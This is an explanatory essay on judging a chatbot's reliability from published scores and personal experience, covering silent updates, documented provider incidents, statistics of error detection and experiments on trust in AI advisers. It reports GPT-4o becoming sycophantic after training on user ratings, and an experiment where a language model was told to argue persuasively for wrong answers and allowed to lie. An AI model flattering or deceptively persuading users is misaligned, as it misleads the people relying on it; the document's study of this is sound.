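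To find out whether the success rate has held after a change, someone has to mark answers from the new set-up, and people rely on records because they can't do that marking themselves. That makes this standard circular, though this is more of a problem for individual users than for testing organisations. A tester needs about 100 marked answers from each set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 75%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall of 3.4 points from 90%, a tester would need about 1,400 from each, or fewer if both set-ups answered the same questions.

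Another solution is to treat the whole product as the source. A patient can use a hospital's record without knowing which doctor will see her, as long as the record includes patients treated by whoever was on duty. Likewise, if testers use the chat interface with its routing and search turned on, their score reflects both. Suppose a chatbot sends 80% of questions to a model that gets 92% of them right, and the rest to a model that gets 80% right. The product is right 89.6% of the time, which is the relevant figure for a user who can't see which model answered. If a label shows that the second model answered, the relevant figure is 80%.

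Oumi tested AI Overviews as a product, but most published scores come from testing a model through its API. Even a product's score stays accurate only while the provider keeps using the same models and sends each a similar share of the questions.

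## Model updates that users are not told about

A chatbot can change while keeping the same name. The daughter has used hers for eight months, so the model that answers her now may not be the one testers scored, even if the one she started with was. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines an update as silent if it materially affects what users get and the provider hasn't publicly disclosed it. Drift is the broader term for change over time in how a system behaves under the same product name.

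Drift has several causes. A provider may train the model further, which gives it new weights, or keep the weights but change the hidden instructions or settings around them. A server fault may unintentionally make answers worse. The provider may also openly replace one model with another. Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users in October 2026, which would have replaced the GPT-5.6 Luna that free users had been getting. When a replacement is announced, people at least know that the old record belongs to a different model.

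### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known early evidence that updates can change how well a model performs comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June.

An earlier version of the study had reported an even bigger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4% on 500 numbers, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in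 the study showed a loss of ability.

The 84% and 51% come from the revised study, which included 500 composite numbers. Its published results can be split by type of number:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes identified correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites identified correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The June version answered "composite" 98.7% of the time, so it scored about what anyone would score by always giving that answer.

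The March score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of those composites end in an even digit or a 5. A system that checked only the last digit, and called every other number prime, would get those composites and all the primes right, for a score of about 84%. GPT-4 may have done more than that in March, but the score isn't evidence that it did. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites with no divisor below 30, which can't be identified by their last digit, and the March version did badly on them.

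They explain the change by distinguishing capability from behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an update. Companies regularly do a cheaper kind of training, called fine-tuning, which affects whether the model uses those capabilities in response to a particular request. For example, the researchers had told GPT-4 to think step by step, but in June it mostly did not, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The instruction had added 24 points to its accuracy in March but made almost no difference in June.

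Whether a model has lost an ability or stopped using it matters less to someone who relies on its answers. In June, GPT-4 answered that 17,077 wasn't prime, which is wrong in either case. Reliability depends on the conditions of use, including how a user usually words her questions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the two kinds of change can affect users in very similar ways, because people find by trial and error which wordings work, and an update can make those wordings fail. If the model still has the ability, a user may be able to recover it by asking differently, but she first has to notice that something is wrong.

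Some of GPT-4's other scores rose and others fell. On questions that required combining several facts, its rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The share of its programming answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. But Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version had added ordinary text around its code, which was enough to make an answer fail, so the fall doesn't show that the code itself had got worse. On 340 questions from the US medical licensing exam, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, a difference that chance could explain.

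The study showed how different two systems called GPT-4 could be. It did not show that OpenAI had secretly altered a version, because developers could use both versions, each labeled with its own date.

### Three changes that the companies explained

Outsiders can rarely see why a chatbot's answers have changed, so the most detailed evidence comes from the companies. Three cases are well documented. OpenAI described one in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Anthropic described the other two in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 23, 2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

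| | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Weights | Server software | Settings, instructions and a bug in the tool |
| First change | April 24, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | March 4, 2026 |
| Last fix | About April 29, 2025 | September 18, 2025 | April 20, 2026 |
| Share affected | Not published | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published |
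| Who noticed first | Some testers before release, then users | Users | Users |
| Time from first change to explanation | 5 days | 43 days | 50 days |

These cases aren't a fair sample of all updates. They caused enough complaints for the companies to investigate, and the companies chose what to publish.

### The ChatGPT update that agreed too much

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so the update probably reached a large share of them.

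The problem came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so the button ratings have the same weakness as Arena's votes.

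OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results on mathematics, coding and general usefulness looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

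VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) attributes the reversal to widespread reports from users. OpenAI added new hidden instructions late on Sunday as a stopgap, began restoring the previous version on Monday and published a first explanation on Tuesday. In less than a week, a regular user could have used the old version, the new one, the new one with extra instructions, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

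OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. At that rate, the daughter's eight months would include about three. The April 2025 update might have had little effect on the model's score on neutrally worded factual questions, but the new version might have been more likely to agree if she had written "It's all right for him to take one, isn't it?"

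### Faults in Claude's servers

None of the three faults that Anthropic described in September 2025 involved new model weights. One fault, which began on August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

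The 0.8% and the 30% are compatible because people send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to a wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In fact, once one message had gone to a wrong server, later messages in that conversation tended to go there too, so some people got many bad answers while others got none. Two users could have disagreed about whether Claude had become worse and both been right about their own conversations.

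The other two faults began in late August and affected how the software picked words. A model's weights produce a probability for every possible next word, and the software chooses from the likely ones. One fault occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong, so a Thai greeting might appear in the middle of an English answer. The other sometimes excluded the most probable word.

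Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual level and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. An ordinary accuracy score would have been of little use at first, because a fault in 0.8% of requests could have lowered it by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer.

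Anthropic added that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. The faults it described would explain the complaints without such a policy, but people outside the company can't check.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew during March and April 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on them nine days before Anthropic published its explanation. The company traced them to three changes:

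- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it tried to make the tool clear old reasoning once when someone returned after an hour away. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
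- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction on April 20, after one of its tests showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic explained the March 4 change in a message inside Claude Code. It had expected only a slight loss, but users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Most of them still kept the new setting, even after Anthropic made it easier to see. A user can learn from a notice which setting has changed, but she still has to find out how much worse it makes the answers to her own questions.

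Anthropic had been looking into complaints since early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the March 26 bug from its engineers. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

None of the three changes affected the API, so someone who tested the same models through it would probably have found no decline while people using Claude Code were getting worse results. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models themselves were not to blame.

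### When the users change instead

People have also complained about models that hadn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu's study of Arena votes found that people were becoming harder to please. They examined fourteen pairs of fixed models that visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later people arrived at the site, the more likely they were to reject both answers in their first vote.

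The votes were blind, so the models' reputations can't explain the rise in rejections. Harder questions could, but rejections also rose on easy ones. Even a fixed model can run on altered servers or with new instructions, so the researchers looked separately at models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The share of rejections rose for those models too. They conclude that people's standards rise as AI in general improves, so a product that stays the same seems to get worse.

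Willison had suspected something similar in 2023. *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* reports that he thought it more likely that people were noticing GPT-4's flaws now that the novelty had worn off. He also criticised the lack of release notes, which left people to guess what had changed.

Goldman's likelihood ratio measures how strongly a complaint supports the claim that a model has changed. If people say that a chatbot "got dumber" about as often when it hasn't changed as when it has, the remark is almost no evidence of a change. A Thai greeting in an English answer is much better evidence, because it can't be explained by users' rising standards. Anthropic said that users helped it find the Claude Code problems by posting specific examples that others could reproduce.

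### How many questions it takes

Suppose the chatbot's accuracy on the daughter's kind of question fell from 90% to 80%, which would double its mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, she would need roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

marked questions from before the change and as many again from after it. The first two numbers set the chance of detection and the risk of a false alarm, the second bracket measures how much scores vary by luck, and the bottom line is the size of the fall, squared.

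A quick check with twenty questions each time would be nearly useless, because the worse version would score at least as well as the better one about one time in four. Even if nothing had changed, the second score would be at least two marks lower about one time in five.

She would also need someone who knows about medicines to mark the answers. She would have to collect the first 200 before the change, when she had no reason to expect it.

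Specialists have more sensitive ways to detect changes. Some APIs report the probability the model gave to each possible next token, as a logarithm. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes experiments that detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning by repeatedly sending one token and requesting one token back. But many APIs don't report these probabilities. The method also shows only that something has changed, so a tester would still have to mark the model's answers to learn whether it had become less accurate.

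A provider's terms of use may also discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies either restricted benchmarking or restricted competing uses in a way that could cover benchmarking.

### What developers get and chat users don't

A developer who uses an API can often "pin" a model, which means choosing a dated version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", and keeping it when a newer one comes out. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, and five documented a way to pin a version.

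Developers who use a general name instead may get a new model without changing anything themselves. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine companies published a list of which dated version each general name currently referred to. Eight kept a public log of changes, but these logs covered launches and prices much more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaved.

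Chatbot users get less information about model updates than developers do. Seven of the companies ran a chatbot as well as an API, and none of them disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. Without that information, users can't pin the version they have. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its log for developers. One researcher did all the scoring, though the other checked the evidence, and companies may know and record far more than they publish.

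Pinning a version works only until the company retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026. Amazon's Bedrock service listed the same model until September 10, so a developer could have kept using it for another 143 days by moving there.

Pinning a model also doesn't keep everything around it constant. The server faults of August 2025 affected people who had chosen a particular Claude model through the API. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested a code that OpenAI attached to API answers to identify the set-up behind them. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent the same question 11,600 times to each of six model names. The four dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for as much as a fifth of any version's answers.

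Ristea and Mavroudis correctly conclude that even a dated name doesn't identify one fixed system, but this doesn't show that the answers became better or worse. The study didn't compare the accuracy of the answers, and the code might change when, for example, OpenAI moves a model to different hardware. OpenAI's newer API doesn't include the code.

Companies could offer stronger guarantees. Replicate, which runs other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new code. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this shows the missing links between tests and products are technically possible. Ordinary users would have little use for such a code, but they could use a dated note in the chat window saying what had changed.

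Public notices can be hard to interpret. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* on its status page. In the first notice, OpenAI listed three affected parts of the API and said it was investigating. "Degraded performance" could mean wrong, slow or missing answers.

### Better on average, worse for someone

Even without silent updates, records go out of date quickly because companies keep releasing new models. The median time a model spends at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index is about seven weeks. At that pace, first place would change hands about five times in the daughter's eight months. A model's accuracy score can stay true after its rank is out of date, because being overtaken doesn't make the model worse. But the score no longer helps her once her provider moves the chatbot to another model.

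Developers usually update a model to improve it, and most updates do raise average scores. A user who knows only that her chatbot has just been updated might reasonably expect it to be slightly better. The GPT-4o update is a reason not to rely too much on that expectation, since it also did well in most of OpenAI's tests.

A model's average score can rise while some kinds of answer get worse. TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'screwed up' the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2* reports that OpenAI had concentrated on the model's technical ability. Altman, its chief executive, said that focusing on some features meant neglecting others. A programmer might have welcomed the update, but someone who used ChatGPT to write letters had reason to be disappointed.

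The same thing can happen within a single subject. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85% by correcting the answers to 10% of all questions and spoiling the answers to another 5%. One user has learned from experience which questions the old version got right and asks only those, so before the update she got only correct answers. The corrections don't help her, because they are all to questions she no longer asks. The spoiled answers are all among the 80% she does ask, so about one in sixteen of her answers is now wrong.

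## A user's own history with a chatbot

Suppose a user has gone eight months without catching her chatbot in a mistake. In some ways this history suits her better than a published score, because it comes from the chat interface she uses and from questions in her own words, and no company chose which results she would see. But a track record is evidence of reliability only if someone judged the past answers accurately. She judged them herself, often without any way of knowing the right answer.

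### Mistakes that nobody notices

Suppose a chatbot gives someone 200 answers, 30 of them wrong, and she notices one mistake in five. She sees 6 mistakes and concludes that the chatbot is wrong 3% of the time. It is actually wrong 15% of the time, so its next answer is five times as likely to be wrong as she thinks.

The error rate a user sees is the real error rate multiplied by the share of mistakes she notices. With 30 wrong answers out of 200, her impression could be any of these:

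| Share of mistakes noticed | Mistakes seen | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 85% |
| Half | 15 | 92.5% |
| One in five | 6 | 97% |
| One in thirty | 1 | 99.5% |

She can't tell from the mistakes she remembers how many the chatbot made, because she doesn't know what share she noticed. If a better chatbot made 10 mistakes in 200 answers and she noticed three in five of them, she would also remember 6.

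A second reader can help the user estimate how many mistakes she missed. Suppose a friend goes through the same 200 answers and finds 10 mistakes, including 2 of the 6 that the user found. The user caught one in five of the friend's 10. If she caught the same share of all the mistakes, her 6 are a fifth of the total, which is about 30. This estimate will be too low if some mistakes are hard for both of them to spot.

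### Thirty right answers in a row

A more careful user might look up each answer in a reliable source. Suppose she checks 30 answers and they are all right. If the chatbot's error rate is *e* and its mistakes are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *e*)³⁰. That is about 55% for an error rate of 2%, 21% for 5%, and 4% for 10%.

The estimate that Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries came from the rule of three. The rule gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a run of *n* right answers. By convention, an error rate is too high if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the rate at which

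(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so *e* is about 3/*n*. For 30 answers the limit is about 10% (9.5% without the approximation).

Drug researchers use the rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. When researchers report seeing no serious adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Someone who has never seen her chatbot make a mistake could ask much the same questions.

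The possible error rate depends heavily on how thoroughly she checked the answers. If she merely read the 30 answers and would have noticed only one in five mistakes, the 10% limit applies only to mistakes she would notice, and the real error rate could be nearly 50%. If she read 200 answers this way without noticing a mistake, the real rate could still be 7.5%.

The rule also applies to smaller groups within a sample, though the approximation is poor for very small ones. If only 5 of her 30 checked answers were about medicines, the exact limit for medicines is 45%. To bring a limit down to 1%, she would need about 300 checked answers with no mistakes. At one a day, that would take ten months, and the provider might well have changed the model by then.

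### The answers that are easy to check

The daughter can tell whether a letter to her landlord sounds right, and she finds out within an hour whether a recipe works, so she checks these answers almost without trying. She rarely checks what the chatbot tells her about tax or medicines, which she knows little about.

Suppose a chatbot gave a user 200 answers, 150 on subjects she knew, with 12 mistakes, and 50 on subjects she didn't, with 18 mistakes. Even if she caught every mistake on the familiar subjects, she would estimate from them that the chatbot was right 92% of the time. On the unfamiliar subjects, where she needed help, it was right only 64% of the time.

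More checking of the same kind wouldn't correct this. After checking a thousand answers about recipes and letters, she would have a very precise estimate of the chatbot's accuracy on those subjects only. Checking every tenth answer, whatever its subject, would be better, but she would sometimes have to call a pharmacist or an accountant, and she uses the chatbot partly because that isn't easy.

Selection can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. A local historian who tests one on her village's history may find it wrong half the time, although it might answer questions about common medicines well. Her expertise would let her judge the answers accurately, but they would all be on an unusually hard subject.

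### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

People might still learn from long use roughly how far to trust a chatbot, even if they couldn't put a number on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool (it goes down). People in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

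Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

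| Experiment | Participant's view on the fifth question | Correct answers shown | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: half right | Switched: always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

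After exclusions, Experiments 1 to 3 had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all psychology students at one American university. About half of the 420 had conversations, and the rest saw only a short message from the adviser. Experiment 4 recruited adults online. Of the 263 participants in the deciding role, 140 had an AI adviser and 123 had a human one. The table gives the results for the AI adviser.

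The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly decided who would see the correct answers. Among people who saw them, the adviser with a good record persuaded 67%, and the one with a bad record persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the good one 38%, a difference that chance could easily explain. This result doesn't show that people prefer bad advisers, and it can't rule out a modest advantage for the good one, but the large advantage seen with feedback was gone. Experiment 2 also found no advantage, though nearly everyone switched in it, which left little room for the adviser's record to matter.

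On the fifth question of Experiment 3, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Participants had started out with the right answer and were, on average, 95% confident in it, but 67% of them let the adviser talk them out of it. This was not good judgement, although they had a reason to trust the adviser, since they had seen it proved right on the previous four questions. Its behaviour changed on the fifth because the researchers had assigned it a false answer.

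### Why a bad record didn't put people off

In Experiment 1, participants watched the adviser fail four times in a row, and 61% of them still took its side on the fifth question. An adviser that is right 80% of the time would get four in a row wrong only about once in 600 tries. Only 37 people had the always-wrong adviser, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 77%. The researchers calculated that about 40% of participants would have switched to its side by chance, because they had been very unsure about the fifth question.

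These people had learned something from the adviser's failures. When it disagreed with them, its success rate fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth, and at the end they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. But they felt confident on those first four questions. When they felt unsure, many of them followed the adviser even though they considered it unreliable.

Participants may have found the adviser's arguments convincing without trusting the adviser much. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line message from the AI giving what it said was the correct answer. Without feedback, 19% followed these messages after a good record and 16% after a bad one, compared with 38% and 48% of those who had a conversation. Most of the adviser's influence in conversation therefore seems to have come from its arguments. Goldman had warned that novices who can't assess an expert's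 argument end up judging how well the expert presents it, and these advisers presented their arguments well.

People also failed to hold suspected mistakes against the adviser. In the conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with participants on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet on the fifth question, an adviser that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

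The participants had some reason for caution, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky, so people are probably better judges of everyday matters. But someone who is confident and mistaken will mark a chatbot's correct answer as an error, so her record will understate the chatbot's accuracy.

Most people trusted the AI before it had any record. In Experiment 4, when the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% sided with the AI and 50% with another participant acting as adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". A good record seemed to help the AI a little, although the evidence depends on which first-question results the researchers used for comparison. It made no clear difference for human advisers, who won people over 51% of the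 time after a good record and 45% after a mixed one. The human advisers may have known too little about the questions to explain even a correct answer well.

### How far the experiments apply to ordinary use

The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. An ordinary chatbot usually makes mistakes without such instructions, and may back down when a user objects. Participants had only five conversations in one sitting, lasting just over a minute each on average in Experiment 1, and earned nothing extra for right answers. The daughter has used her chatbot for months and cares about her father's health, so she might learn more than the participants did.

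However, the daughter has a harder problem than they had. An adviser that is always wrong is easy to identify once someone shows you the answers. A chatbot that is right 85% of the time has about a 52% chance of answering four questions without a mistake, so even a person who learned every correct answer would often find no errors. The daughter rarely finds out whether the chatbot's medical answers were right.

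Jones and colleagues tested only two extremes, immediate feedback from the experimenters and no feedback. Outside a laboratory, people often get something in between, such as a news story that conflicts with the chatbot's answer or a friend who doubts it. The experiments don't show how much people learn from such hints.

### Learning about an adviser from agreement

Earlier experiments found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without seeing the right answers. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020), 46 people looked at two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more dots. They then heard from one of four virtual advisers, each with a photo of a face and a recorded voice, and could revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever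 their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

The group without feedback still gave more weight to advice from the accurate advisers. They also tended to rate those advisers as more competent, though chance could explain that difference.

They could have done this by noticing how often each adviser agreed with them. If a person is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, and their mistakes are independent, then on a question with two options they agree with probability

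*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The chance that a participant and an adviser agree is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. Participants were right about 71% of the time, so they would agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate adviser on about 54%. Each adviser gave advice about 100 times, so the better one would agree with a participant roughly eight more times. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also take their own confidence into account, and lower their opinion of an adviser most when it contradicts something they felt sure about.

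This clue disappears when a person is only guessing, because if *a* is 50%, the formula gives 50% whatever the adviser's accuracy. Jones and colleagues chose their first four questions so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two, so neither agreement nor confidence could help anyone tell a good adviser from a bad one. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Their participants also had only four questions to learn from, compared with a hundred in the other study.

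The daughter knows a good deal about cooking, so when her chatbot agrees with her about a recipe, that is some evidence that it is right. She would be guessing about drug interactions, so its agreement there would be almost no evidence.

Agreement also misleads when two people tend to make the same mistakes. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung independently varied how accurate advisers were and how often they agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and didn't reliably tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. Accuracy had some effect on whose advice they followed, but agreement had a larger one. Even participants who received feedback gave advisers some extra credit for agreeing.

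A language model may share its users' misconceptions because it learned from text that people wrote. It may also side with whoever is asking, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update. In either case, its users could come to think of it as more reliable when it was only more agreeable. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that the odds of a participant switching were about two and a half times as high when the model's first message flattered them. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the switching.

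An absurd answer can also show people that an adviser is unreliable. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that advisers quickly acquire a reputation, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In one of the study's tasks, as Jones and colleagues describe it, people guessed the dates of historical events and saw an adviser's estimates. Someone who doesn't know when the United States Constitution was signed still knows that it wasn't 1450. A chatbot can make a poor answer harder to recognise by adding a plausible explanation.

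### What people do after catching a hallucination

Some users do catch mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and had many open questions. Five people had never used a language model. Of the rest, 68% had noticed a hallucination, 18% hadn't and 14% weren't sure. The 18% may have encountered fewer hallucinations than the others, or missed more of them.

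When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large one. Some said their trust depended on the task. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be right. Another used it as much as before but had become a little suspicious.

Ryser and colleagues interpret these replies as calibration, meaning that people adjust their trust to suit how reliable the system is. The survey shows that people adjust their trust, but it can't show that they adjust it by the right amount, because nobody measured how often ChatGPT had been right on their questions. Someone who trusts it 75% on important matters is well calibrated if it is right 75% of the time, but badly calibrated if it is right 50% or 95% of the time.

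The survey also does not show what people actually did. In it, 38% said they always checked ChatGPT's answers, 51% said sometimes and 11% said never. Some of those who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting its summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people often followed advisers they had rated as unreliable, which is another reason for doubt.

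Many people decide what to check by how an answer looks. One respondent said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This saves time and will catch some mistakes, but it gives a distorted record. Suppose a user checks the 20 oddest of her 200 answers and finds 6 of them wrong. Dividing by all 200 answers gives an error rate of 3%, while dividing by the 20 she checked gives 30%. If 24 of the 180 answers she left unchecked are also wrong, the real rate is 15%.

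Ryser and colleagues advise users to rely on intuition, especially when they can't check an answer, but warn that it can produce unjustified confidence. Intuition works best on answers that contradict each other or common sense, so it may not help users spot a wrong dose in a well-written reply.

The survey changed some people's minds while they were taking it. After seeing its example of a hallucination, one person wrote, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Until then, that person had never considered that some of those answers might have been false.

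Most respondents came through the researchers' university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for users in general. People who had given up on chatbots after a bad experience may also have been less likely to answer. Asking friends about a chatbot can produce the same bias, because those who still use it are more likely to have had good experiences.

### When ordinary use gives feedback

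Some tasks give users almost the kind of feedback that worked in the experiments. A programmer who asks for a short script can run it and see within seconds whether it crashes. If she does this several times a day, she will soon have tested hundreds of scripts. She also knows what to blame for a failure, because each script runs or fails on her own computer. She can reasonably rely on this experience when deciding whether to ask for another script.

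Even a user who runs the code and formulas a chatbot writes for her may miss some mistakes. A spreadsheet formula that leaves out the last row of a column doesn't crash, and its total looks reasonable. If she checks only that the code runs, she learns how often it runs, but it may be correct much less often. She could find more mistakes by first trying the formula on a few numbers she has added up herself.

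In other cases, the feedback is slow or ambiguous. Jones and colleagues say that the results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear, and that a job application can fail for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot's help. They add that some questions about history, politics or personal relationships never get a decisive answer.

The outcome of following medical advice can mislead users about whether the advice was right. Suppose that taking a painkiller with a blood thinner raised the chance of a serious bleed from 1% to 3%. If a chatbot wrongly told 100 families that the combination was safe, and they all followed its advice, about 97 of them would see nothing go wrong and would probably remember the answer as a good one. If it correctly told another 100 families to avoid the painkiller, about one of the patients would have a serious bleed anyway, and that family might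 well blame the chatbot.

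## How people read scores and generalise from examples

A user who has seen her chatbot get some things right still has to guess what else it will get right. If it correctly converts a recipe from cups to grams, she may expect it to handle a mortgage calculation too, but she probably won't conclude anything about its knowledge of medieval history. In effect, she is choosing a reference class. She has to make a similar guess when she reads a published score and decides what 92% on an exam means for her own question. Researchers have run experiments on how people make these guesses and have interviewed people who choose models at work.

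### What one answer leads people to expect

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will get another right. They write *b*(*x* | *x′*) for a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will get question *x* right after she has seen its answer to question *x′*. If this equals her belief before she saw the answer to *x′*, she learned nothing from that answer about how the model will do on *x*.

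To measure the function, the researchers paid people online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change the estimate. The survey did not name any models. Its questions came from the 57 subjects in MMLU and from 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems meant to be difficult for language models. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements across these 79 tasks.

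Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that probably would, and asked people about more of those. As a result, their data contain far more changes of mind than a random sample would.

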